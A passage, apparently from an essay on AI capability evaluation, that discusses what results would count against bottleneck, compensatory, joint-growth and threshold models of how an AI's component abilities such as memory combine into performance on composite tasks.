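It would count against the bottleneck model if, in systems with opposite strengths and weaknesses, large improvements to strong components regularly raised composite performance as much as equal improvements to weak ones. For memory, the most damaging result would be an AI that does months-long jobs well without any lasting memory. Both sides would have to agree beforehand whether a file of notes counts as lasting memory. Otherwise, supporters of the compensatory model would call the result compensation, while supporters of the bottleneck model would say the AI had gained the missing component.

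Failed workarounds would count against the compensatory view only if people had tried hard to find good ones. Suppose developers improved everything except a system's memory, tried several kinds of outside support and gave the system time to adapt, but its success on the composite tasks did not change. If a modest improvement in memory then raised success sharply, it would be hard to argue that strengths elsewhere can make up for poor memory.

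Joint growth would be harder to defend if boosting one component left the others learning no faster than in a control model. If this happened for many pairs of abilities, the strong correlations between AI test scores would need another explanation, such as shared training data. A negative result for one pair would mean little, since better hearing, for example, isn't expected to improve arithmetic.

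The mixed rule, in which nothing works below certain floors and strengths compensate for weaknesses above them, is the hardest to refute, because its defenders can always move a floor after seeing the results. Stating the floors in advance makes the rule testable. For example, a predicted memory floor of 0.3 would be wrong if other strengths made up for poor memory as well at 0.2 as at 0.4.
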